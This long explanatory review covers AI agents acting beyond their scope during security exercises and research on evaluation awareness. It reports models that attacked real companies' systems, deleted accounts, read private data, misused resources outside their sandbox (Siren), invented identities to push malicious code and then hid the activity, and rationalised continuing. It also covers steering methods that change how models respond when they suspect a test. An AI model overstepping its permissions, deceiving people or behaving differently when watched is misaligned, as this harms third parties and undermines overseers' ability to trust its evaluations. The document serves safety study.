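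Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Both have possible innocent explanations. Doubt about whether the next step would work, rather than about the simulation, could have raised the score for "probably". A "real" payment page may mean a working page rather than an error message, or the NLA may have inferred that the page was real from the name of a well-known payment company. Without a rate for the same signal in a run that really was simulated, nobody can tell whether 19% is high.

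The investigators also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this phrase may simply describe the text, because the model was arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

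### The internal research model

The internal research model took the question more seriously, spending roughly 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real. It found mixed evidence. For instance, the certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage location was missing. As it had with Mythos 5, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to a separate copy of the model, which judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had classified 31% as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest.

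The contrast with Mythos 5's 1% is partly a sampling effect, because this comparison covers only the period when the model was debating whether its environment was simulated. Still, the model repeated its error in 75% of reruns of the debate, concluding that it was in a simulation. When the investigators supplied only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, it attacked none of the real targets, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

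The model may have made that search partly because, under the original instructions, it would have had no way to finish if it found that the internet was real. In another experiment, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target, and 40% of the time within ten turns of the debate about realism.

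When the investigators suggested to the model that it had treated the evidence unevenly, it admitted at least some bias in every answer and full bias in 60% of them. In 28%, it changed its conclusion to "real". The investigators described the bias before asking about it, so in some of these answers the model may have simply been agreeing with them.

The reruns also weaken the encouragement that Anthropic had taken from this model in July. From the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It is unclear how much this matters over a longer run. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 120 actions would be

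1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49

or about even. But if the decisions depend on one another, a model that has carried on once may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The investigators then wrote the beginning of the model's next thought and let it continue from there:

| Inserted thought | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The environment is real | 100% |
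| Neutral | 14% |
| The internet is simulated | 0% |

Replacing the company's name and other details with obviously fictional ones also reduced the rate to 0%. Inserting the conclusion "real" changed the model's behavior far more than the neutral insertion did. The model reliably acted on that conclusion once it was inserted, so its difficulty was in reaching it from the evidence. The inserted thought is only text, so the experiment does not show which activations produced the effect, or that the model held the same conclusion before the insertion.

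The activation tools found no sign, in this model's original reasoning, of an unstated belief that the environment was real. They did detect rationalisation at one point, where the model had established that its internet access was real but kept constructing reasons to continue. In 225 of 300 answers to follow-up questions, the model said it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those 225 it continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. A stable rationalisation signal appeared in ten of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This control does not rule out the innocent reading, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing for the NLA to describe.

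### The replication and its flaw

A handful of transcripts is too few to estimate how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. It counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 similar scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

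| Model | Severe harm (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is the worst in both columns. The newer models look moderately dangerous in one and almost harmless in the other. The first column counts more kinds of action, and the model that ran Anthropic's scenarios was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of context in the second set, so its 8% may be too low.

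In all of Anthropic's runs with severe harm, the model described something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed the people it dealt with were bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only when they called the environment a simulation.

The models that called the replication simulated were right, which makes their reasoning hard to judge. A model that writes "this is simulated" may be reasoning badly, as Mythos 5 did on the live internet, or it may have noticed that another model was writing the messages from its supposed colleagues. The replication cannot distinguish these explanations, so the 31% rate could overstate how often Opus 5 would harm real systems. Anthropic also found that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take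 severe actions even when they had concluded that the environment was fake. This comparison is more useful because it partly controls for what the models concluded.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the scenarios designed by Järviniemi and colleagues, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The newer models' low rates of harmful actions may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the researchers decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. They recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when a model calls its environment simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding that models mistook real use for a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

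### Which of the four claims the incidents support

The claim with the strongest support is that an agent's conclusions about whether its environment is simulated influence what it does next, provided the agent had those conclusions in front of it as text. A single line of tool output closed off Mythos 5's original route, and an inserted thought decided whether the research model stopped. What an agent has already done also seems to influence its conclusions, because Mythos 5 became less willing to admit real-world impact after it had committed to a plan.

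The results only partly support the claim that the models updated their views on whether the environment was real. New evidence changed what they wrote at a given moment, but the change did not last. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet, but by the next action it had reasoned its way out of that view. The results also count against the accuracy of what the models wrote about their environment, but leave open whether they represented it accurately internally.

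There is little evidence that the distinction between real and simulated environments can be decoded from the model's activations. Neither tool has a measured error rate for this task. Anthropic could estimate one from its transcripts of Mythos 5 on the live internet and in simulated versions of the same kind of exercise. If NLA readings were also "real" for 19% of comparable actions in the simulations, the 19% found in the incident would be very weak evidence that the model represented the two environments differently.

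## Permission and ownership: whether agents track what they may touch

An agent that correctly recognises a system as real still has to work out whether it may act on that system, which depends on who owns it and who gave permission. A company can hire strangers to attack its own website, but the organisers of a security exercise can't authorise an attack on anybody else's. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got this wrong because they took outside systems to be part of the exercise.

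### Claude Opus 4.7 and a company with a similar name

Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application to find a user's name. It attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose web application it could reach through the accidental internet connection. It wrote in its reasoning that this was a real website and, later, that the 433 people in the database were real users. Over about 150 actions, it downloaded email addresses, read private data, deleted an account and retrieved chat histories. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. The model attacked this company in four separate runs of the exercise.

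Anthropic interrupted the transcript at several points during the attack to question the model about the target. The model said the target was a real operating company 89% of the time, and said it had authorisation to access the system 75% of the time. Its remaining answers to both questions were "unsure".

The model expressed more doubt when asked a more open question. On average, it gave a 47% probability that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that somebody had built the system for the exercise, and 25% that the company was real and unrelated. A 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company is far too high to justify deleting accounts.

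The mistake is easier to understand given the prompt, which said there was no internet access. If that had been true, the organisers would have had to set up everything the agent could reach. Opus 4.7 relied on the matching names and on being able to reach the website from the exercise network, and both would be decent evidence in a correctly built exercise. But when Anthropic replayed key moments, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

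The investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system. In every answer, the model conceded that its actions were not permitted. In one exchange, it had first estimated a 95% probability that it was authorised, reasoning that taking part in an exercise with a predefined target was sufficient authorisation. After the second question, it wrote that it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a production system, listed what it should not have done, and stopped trying to capture the flag.

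So the model could apply the ordinary rule about permission when somebody raised it. It is less clear whether the model had been aware of the problem during the attack, because the second question was strongly leading. It mentioned a real company's production system and asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission. A useful control would be to ask who had authorised the attack on the fictional company's server, which was the assigned target. If the model backed down there too, its concessions would mostly reflect the pressure of the question.

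### Evidence of ownership and orders to keep out

Anthropic also resampled the Opus 4.7 transcript after adding different pieces of text. The table shows how often the model then acted against the real company.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Domain registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
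| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If so, the banner reduced the number of reruns with the more intrusive actions from ten to one, and the true rate for the last row, where the observed rate is zero, could still be a few percent.

Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour depended more on whether the attack seemed authorised than on whether the target was real. The banner and the note support the claim that apparent authorisation mattered. The registration record is a weak test of whether the target being real mattered, because the model had already accepted that the company was real. A better test would have been to make the company look fictional and check whether attacks became more common.

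Anthropic placed nine models at the point where Opus 4.7 first found the company. Nearly all of them acknowledged, close to 100% of the time, that the systems were real. Yet the share of reruns in which a model held back on its next turn ranged from about 17% for Opus 4.7 to about 82% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Since the models agreed about what was real, something else must explain the spread. They may have judged permission differently, but they may also have differed in general caution or in their reluctance to continue a transcript that another model had written.

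Another problem is that the banner and the note are both orders. A banner that forbids access gives the model a rule to obey as well as a clue about who owns the system, so the model may have simply obeyed the rule without changing its view of who owns the system. A cleaner experiment would add evidence that the company had never heard of the exercise, without forbidding anything. The operator's note had a larger effect than the banner, but it was more forcefully worded and also came in the user's turn, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

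### An agent that briefly suspected the truth

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found a way onto the internet, broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

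The agent never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. When questioned, it said in 79% of its answers that the machines had been built for the exercise and in 21% that they were real systems whose owners were taking part. It never answered that they most likely belonged to unrelated third parties, and it always said that it was authorised.

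The model came close to the truth once, around action 904, when it noted that the machines were probably not part of its challenge and could be random cloud servers. Such doubts appeared in 1% of its reasoning passages, all in the same stretch of the run. By action 1271, it was treating the simultaneous start of a group of machines as a sign that the exercise had set them up. Mythos 5's doubts about the simulation also failed to last, so losing hold of a correct idea may be a more general weakness than a bias towards believing that things are simulated.

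Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model kept trying to quit. This assessment is preliminary. Anthropic read the model's reasoning and asked follow-up questions, but ran no resampling experiments on this transcript.

### How a scope reminder loses its force

In all four incidents the agent had to infer the scope. Stating the scope explicitly works, at least at first. Anthropic inserted a user message into the Mythos 5 transcript, near points where the model had taken harmful actions. The message told the model to touch only the hosts, services and accounts explicitly named in the task.

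| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the runs of Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

One explanation is that information about the boundary was no longer active inside the model when it chose its next step, even though the text was still in its prompt three turns later. Something similar happened to the small Qwen model's record of login states after a few irrelevant turns. Nobody knows whether a model the size of Mythos 5 has the same problem.

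The other explanation is that the model still had the boundary available but other considerations outweighed it. The experiments on the UK incident favour this explanation. Mythos 5 continued its attack even where it said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope. In at least one of the few runs where it ignored a written order not to attack, it had not forgotten the order. Järviniemi and colleagues show that its reasoning discussed the contradiction between that order and the rest of its notes before it went ahead.

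The decline in the reminder experiment is hard to interpret because the turns between the reminder and the action appear to come from the original run, in which nobody had given a reminder. The transcript therefore shows an agent ignoring a clear order up to three times, and the model may treat the order as inapplicable or just continue the pattern. In an ordinary run, the model would already have stopped nine times out of ten, so these turns would usually not exist. Filling the gap with harmless turns, such as reading documentation, would help identify the cause of the decline. If the model still stopped 90% of the time, the cause would be the continued attack in the transcript, not the distance from the reminder.

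### Internet access for one purpose

The UK AI Security Institute allowed agents to use the internet so that they could download tools for a security challenge, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

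In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. This suggests that it expected the maintainer to object, but it is weak evidence that it knew it lacked permission, because an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise might also have hidden its activity. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

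The agents were allowed to use the open internet, but only in some ways. They had not been told to limit what they did there or to avoid deceiving people. UK AISI says that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Two months later, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) described alignment as including "respecting the limits it has been given". But nobody had written down the limit that mattered most in these runs, even though almost any human tester would have inferred it.

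A misconfigured prompt partly explains why agents went out of scope. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built afterwards did name a target as in scope. Besides the four Claude models discussed earlier, they tested GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol (7%), and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 (both 0%). When Opus 5.5 held back, the reasons in its transcripts were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, they were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Obstacles were also the main reasons for Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers call these classifications indicative, because many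 transcripts mixed several reasons. Even so, GPT-5.5's 0% rate is poor evidence that it respects scope, and the rate might rise in a version that was better at creating accounts.

GPT-6 Astra is nearly the opposite of Opus 4.7. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks on the outsider were still out of scope, because the instructions named a different target. An agent can therefore correctly believe that its environment isn't real and still break the rules it was given.

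### Siren: a sandbox with a way out

In the incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute, the agents had a working internet connection. Anthropic said in July that none of the Claude models involved had deliberately tried to escape the test environment. In a later review of other internal evaluations, it found that models had taken advantage of misconfigured sandboxes but had not compromised anything outside them. Siren, which Anthropic published in November 2026, tests what an agent does when its sandbox has a flaw and something useful is outside.

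*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which an agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help to finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives more detail. Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, built with several common isolation technologies, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The task description may add urgency or include a request to search for something, but it never includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first so that nothing real is at risk. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

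Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable justification. Anthropic counts only the last as misaligned. For example, listing the contents of a folder that should have been hidden counts as reaching outside. Logging in with someone else's password to finish the job could count as unjustified use.

| Model | Misuse of outside resources |
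|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. If all misuse began with reaching outside, about 2% to 8% of the cases of reaching outside ended in misuse. The newest models therefore seem to act as if they may explore the edge of the sandbox but mostly may not use other people's credentials. That distinction would be fairly sensible if nobody had told the agent where the edge was, since engineers often find faults by looking around. It is still risky, because looking around can expose private data.

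The results also cast doubt on an earlier test. In September, Anthropic reported how often models tried to break out of sandboxes that another language model was simulating. The rate was 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Claude Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. In Siren, which tests the same boundary using working sandboxes with real flaws, Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources in about one scenario in eight. Siren's bait may be more tempting, or Mythos 5.1 may have recognised the simulated scenarios as tests.

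### What changes when the rules are stated

Anthropic then told the models in the system prompt what type of sandbox they were in, what limits applied to their access, and that they should stop and report when they lacked permission. 杨 reports that this reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by between 68% and 96%. For the newest models, the rate fell from at least 21% to about 2% or less, a drop of roughly 90% or more, so the 68% figure must belong to an older model.

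This suggests that much of the time, agents reached outside the boundary because they were unsure of the rules, not because they were willing to break rules they knew. But the added text both stated the boundary and gave the agent an acceptable way to finish without crossing it. The second part could matter a great deal, since the internal research model in the July incidents reliably gave up after losing its target once its instructions let it end the task without penalty. Testing the two parts separately would show how much each contributes.

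The effect is also weak evidence about whether an agent can find a boundary for itself. An agent following a stated rule has to understand it and recognise when it applies. Opus 4.7 had no such rule and would have had to infer from a company's users and history that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic combined the description with a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it runs. Misuse then fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. The company warns that these rates are from a particular test and don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. It also warns that none of the measures replaces a properly configured sandbox.

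Evaluation awareness is another reason for caution. In *When an agent can escape*, the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) relays a caveat from Anthropic that newer models may be more careful in Siren because they suspect a test. A password just outside a broken sandbox is a classic trap, and a model that leaves it alone for that reason might still use one left there by accident. A system prompt full of sandbox rules could also make a scenario look more like a test, which might explain part of the improvement.

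### Training or test awareness

The same uncertainty affects the UK results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that models knew they were being tested, because newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Even when asked afterwards, Mythos 5 identified the run as an alignment test in only 45% of its answers. After reading runs in which models resumed the original attack, the researchers think Opus 5.5's good behaviour there may partly reflect suspicion of a test.

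In its September report, Anthropic tentatively attributed this to training. The company had developed tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without. It released the version trained without them, because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

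A later experiment supports this view. Starting from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained a new version with a wider range of such tasks. It then ran 60 simulations per version and scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new version about 2.8.

This is better evidence than a comparison between model generations, because both versions came from the same checkpoint, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. The score measures biased reasoning, which is only one cause of permission errors, and Opus 4.7's failure to ask who owned a website was closer to carelessness. Practice with artificially blocked tasks might also teach a model to recognise evaluations built around a blocked task, so better training could partly cause greater evaluation awareness. For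 the Siren results, 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved, although it suspects that training on boundaries contributed.

### Internal evidence about permission

Almost all of this evidence is what the models did and wrote. Anthropic read activations from the runs of Mythos 5 and the internal research model, but it looked for signs of realism, doubt and rationalisation, not permission. It reported no activation readings for Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.6, the models whose mistakes concerned scope, so it is unknown whether either model internally distinguished the exercise's systems from other people's.

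Older research concerns a related boundary, between the user's instructions and other text the model reads during a task. In *Are you still on track!?* (2024), Abdelnabi and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions that the user never gave. They recorded a model's activations before and after it read the outside text, and trained a linear probe on the difference. The probe could detect when the text had diverted the model from the user's task, even in kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

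That result is relevant because an agent's permissions often depend on who wrote something. A web page, for example, usually can't authorise an action the way an operator can. But a probe can detect that a new instruction has arrived even if the model doesn't represent who had the authority to give it. Testing the same instruction in the user's message and in a tool result would distinguish these two possibilities. The probes that recover which earlier tool call supplied an input also concern source, but where a password came from doesn't determine whether the agent may use it.

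A direct test of whether an agent represents permission would have it run the same command on four kinds of target: simulated and permitted, simulated and forbidden, real and permitted, real and forbidden. A researcher could train a probe for permission on the simulated targets and test it on the real ones. If the probe still worked, it could not be detecting only realism. Some of the forbidden targets would need to have no explicit notice, only indirect signs of an unrelated owner, because a probe trained on notices might detect only their wording.

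The same probe could help explain why scope reminders fade. If its score stayed at "forbidden" for three turns while Mythos 5 stopped less and less often, the boundary would still be encoded and something else would be outweighing it. If the score drifted back towards "permitted", the model would have either lost the information about the boundary or reasoned its way to treating the action as permitted.

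## Steering the representation and watching behaviour

A probe might show that Claude Mythos 5 still encoded "forbidden" three turns after a reminder, but not whether that encoding had any effect on its next action. Researchers can test this with steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction and checking whether behaviour changes too. So far, they have mainly steered evaluation awareness, and mostly on single prompts.

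### Adding a direction to the activations

The researcher starts with a direction v, often the same one that serves as a probe. At one or more layers, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h + αv

where α is the strength. Take v = (0.6, 0.8), the direction from the earlier two-number example, and h = (3, 4), which scores 5 on it. With α = 2 the activation becomes (4.2, 5.6) and scores 7, and with α = −2 it becomes (1.8, 2.4) and scores 3. The model computes its remaining layers from the changed activation and writes its response as usual. The researcher repeats this for several values of α, and for random directions of the same length as v.

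Heidari and colleagues multiplied their direction by the average length of the model's activations, so that α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Without such scaling, the same α could make a large change in one model and a negligible one in another.

Steering tests whether the model can use a direction v, since adding v would change nothing if later layers did not use it. But an effect does not show that the model normally relies on v. Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested. In four of six models, even the best layer's correlation was weaker than one obtained with random directions. Yet steering towards "evaluation" made some models mention tests far more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B, from starting averages below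 0.1.

Donnelly and colleagues saw something similar in the model they had trained to mark evaluations with a symbol. The vector built from the same 16 pairs of prompts was useless for predicting the symbol, but it was the best of their vectors at changing how often the symbol appeared without harming performance. Plain instructions in the prompt worked better than any of the vectors.

A large α can also damage the model, and the damage can look like the effect the researcher wants to find. A confused model might miss the compromising email in a blackmail test and so appear well behaved. It might also answer a harmful request with fragments that a grader counts as compliance because they contain no refusal. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and Heidari and colleagues left these out of the model's averages. Excluding them is reasonable, but the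 remaining responses may not be typical. They also report no random-direction runs for steering, so some of the increases could come from disturbing the model in general.

### Editing the weights of reasoning models

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, changed the weights instead of the activations. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether a website or organisation sounded real or fictional, for example through an address containing "mock". They gave these requests to three open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters. Another language model then marked passages in the reasoning that contained a suspicion that the user was testing the model, and passages without one for comparison. They trained a probe on the activations for these passages to find the direction used to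 change the weights.

The edit concerns the part of each layer called the feedforward block, which multiplies its input x by a matrix. Each row w of the matrix determines how strongly one unit responds. Abdelnabi and Salem found the 800 rows that pointed most nearly along the probe direction m, and replaced each one with

w + αm

This changes the unit's input by α(m·x), which depends on the activation x. If x has no component along m, the edit does nothing at that unit. The edit therefore mostly amplifies or weakens a signal that is already present, whereas activation steering adds the same vector every time.

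The edits greatly changed how often the models wrote about being tested. To measure behaviour, the researchers used a separate set of 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from either Stanford University or "Test University". They counted how often the model called the tool that would produce the forgery.

| Model and edit | Stated suspicion of a test | Harmful tool calls, real name | Harmful tool calls, fictional name |
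|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, unedited | 17.7% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B, less aware | 0.8% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| QwQ-32B, more aware | 57.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, unedited | 22.9% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, less aware | 6.2% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, more aware | 44.7% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, unedited | 11.7% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, less aware | 0.9% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
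| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, more aware | 27.9% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

QwQ and the DeepSeek model complied more when the edit raised their awareness of being tested and somewhat less when it lowered that awareness. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when the edit lowered awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that Qwen3 had been complying less because it suspected a test without saying so, and that safety tests could therefore underestimate how often it would comply in real use.

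The edits to Qwen3 could have raised compliance by damaging the model's ability to refuse, whether they increased or decreased its awareness of being tested. If that awareness had been restraining the model, increasing it should have lowered compliance or left it unchanged, but compliance rose slightly. The researchers allowed edits up to five times as strong for lowering awareness as for raising it, and they report no edits along random directions. The results for the other two models are harder to explain as damage, because opposite edits had opposite effects.

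The effect on compliance may also be narrow. On the original requests and on HarmBench, the edits did not significantly change how often the models carried out the task. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the grader may have missed partial compliance in long answers. The tool-call measure avoids that problem, but it can count a model as complying even when the model fills in the tool call with something harmless.

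### Why awareness can push either way

A model that suspects a test could suspect at least two things: that the user is testing its safety, which gives it a reason to refuse, or that the scenario is hypothetical, which gives it a reason to comply. In some of the passages that Abdelnabi and Salem collected, the model wondered whether the user was checking that it would refuse, and decided to refuse. In others, it noted that the blog in the request was fake and concluded that writing the content was safe.

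The researchers trained their probe only on the first kind of suspicion, but steering with it changed both. In QwQ, steering towards awareness raised the share of responses that treated the scenario as hypothetical from 32% to 71%. The change in compliance could therefore come from either belief, and how much each contributes may differ between models.

Nayan and colleagues separated the two by adding text to the HarmBench requests, which changes the evidence without directly editing the activations. Across 35 open models, the average compliance rate was 18.0% with no added text. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Describing the situation as hypothetical changed compliance little in most models but raised it by 30 percentage points in one, Qwen2 7B.

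So "a grader is watching" and "this is real" pushed behaviour the same way, although one suggests a test and the other suggests deployment. A single direction from deployment to test cannot capture this. *Steering Towards Automated Grading Degrades Alignment* reports a replication on a Qwen model that hints at something similar. A vector about only the evaluator raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 42, while one about only the grading criterion lowered it to 13. A random vector raised the score by 5 points, to 24, so the 6-point decrease may be noise, but the 23-point increase probably isn't.

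### One layer or several

Nayan and colleagues also steered activations, but their first results were much weaker. They added a test-or-deployment direction at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B, with strengths up to 1.2, and asked each model whether transcripts came from tests. The AUROC changed by at most 0.017.

This is weaker evidence against steering than it seems. If steering raises a model's score for every transcript by the same amount, the ranking of transcripts and the AUROC stay the same, even though the model may now classify all of them as tests. The share of transcripts classified as tests would better measure whether steering worked. A steering strength of 1.2 may also have been small for these models.

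Adding the direction at three layers at once had larger effects. The researchers did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layers 4, 9 and 15, with α = 0.8:

| Measure | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AUROC for identifying test transcripts | −0.123 | +0.009 |
| Change in success rate of harmful requests | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

Steering made the model more likely to classify both test and real transcripts as tests. The share it classified as tests rose from 79% to 85% for test transcripts and from 67% to 83% for real ones. Steering did modest general damage, lowering accuracy from 84.8% to 81.8% on mathematics problems and from 61.4% to 60.2% on general knowledge questions.

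With a negative strength, a random direction lowered the AUROC almost as much as the learned direction did, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that random directions reproduced none of the effects. The learned direction lowered it from 0.676 to 0.601, and the random direction lowered it to 0.608. Both changes were statistically significant, so there is almost no reason to credit this effect to the learned direction. The paper gives only one control figure per condition, so readers can't tell how much the effects of random directions vary. Testing twenty or more random directions per condition would show whether the learned direction's effect is unusual.

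Steering towards "evaluation" made Llama comply with more harmful requests, whereas telling models about a grader in the text experiment made them comply with fewer on average. The results may differ because the direction is closer to "this is only an exercise" than to "somebody is checking". The steering effect might also be specific to Llama, since the text experiment's averages cover 35 models.

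Heidari and colleagues show that steering one layer can work, at least for changing what a model writes about tests. In several models the effect was concentrated in a few layers, so a researcher who tries only one or two layers may miss it. In Olmo 3 7B the effect grew with each training stage, but in the 32B version the base model responded most strongly.

### Why a random direction is an easy control

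Even if a steering vector has a much larger effect than random vectors of the same length, that is weak evidence that the effect comes from a particular concept. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction the model uses. Their typical cosine similarity is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which means less than 2% of the random vector's length lies along that direction. A vector built from real sentences is much more likely to contain something the model responds to, whether or not it is the intended concept.

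*SteerCheck* (2026) examines this problem for steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It considers a tougher control, in which the researcher randomly swaps the labels within some of the contrasting pairs and recomputes the direction. The new direction comes from the same sentences and method, but the labels no longer consistently mark sycophancy.

This control can be too strict. Suppose that 16 pairs all give the same difference, and the researcher swaps the two members of six pairs. The average is then (10 − 6)/16, or a quarter, of the original vector. Rescaling it to the original length restores the original vector exactly, so the control would have the same effect as the real direction even if that effect were genuine. Real pairs differ, which makes the overlap smaller, but *SteerCheck* found that much of the original direction could survive, even when it matched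 vectors by how much they changed the model's output probabilities. Researchers should therefore report how closely each control resembles the direction under test.

Steering with a related concept can also produce the same effect as steering with the concept being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered models with features associated with scheming and with sycophancy, and both increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount. With only a random control for comparison, researchers could have attributed the increase specifically to scheming.

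### Steering in audits before release

Companies have reason to suppress evaluation awareness because they want to know how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test. The need is growing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models did.

Researchers can check the method on a model they have deliberately trained to act differently under test, because they know which behaviour they are trying to recover. Hua and colleagues (2025) worked on steering evaluation-aware models to act as they would in deployment. According to Heidari and colleagues, intervening on activations weakened the evaluation-aware behaviour and made outputs more like those in deployment. Success on such a model is encouraging, but deliberate training may have produced a cleaner signal than ordinary models contain.

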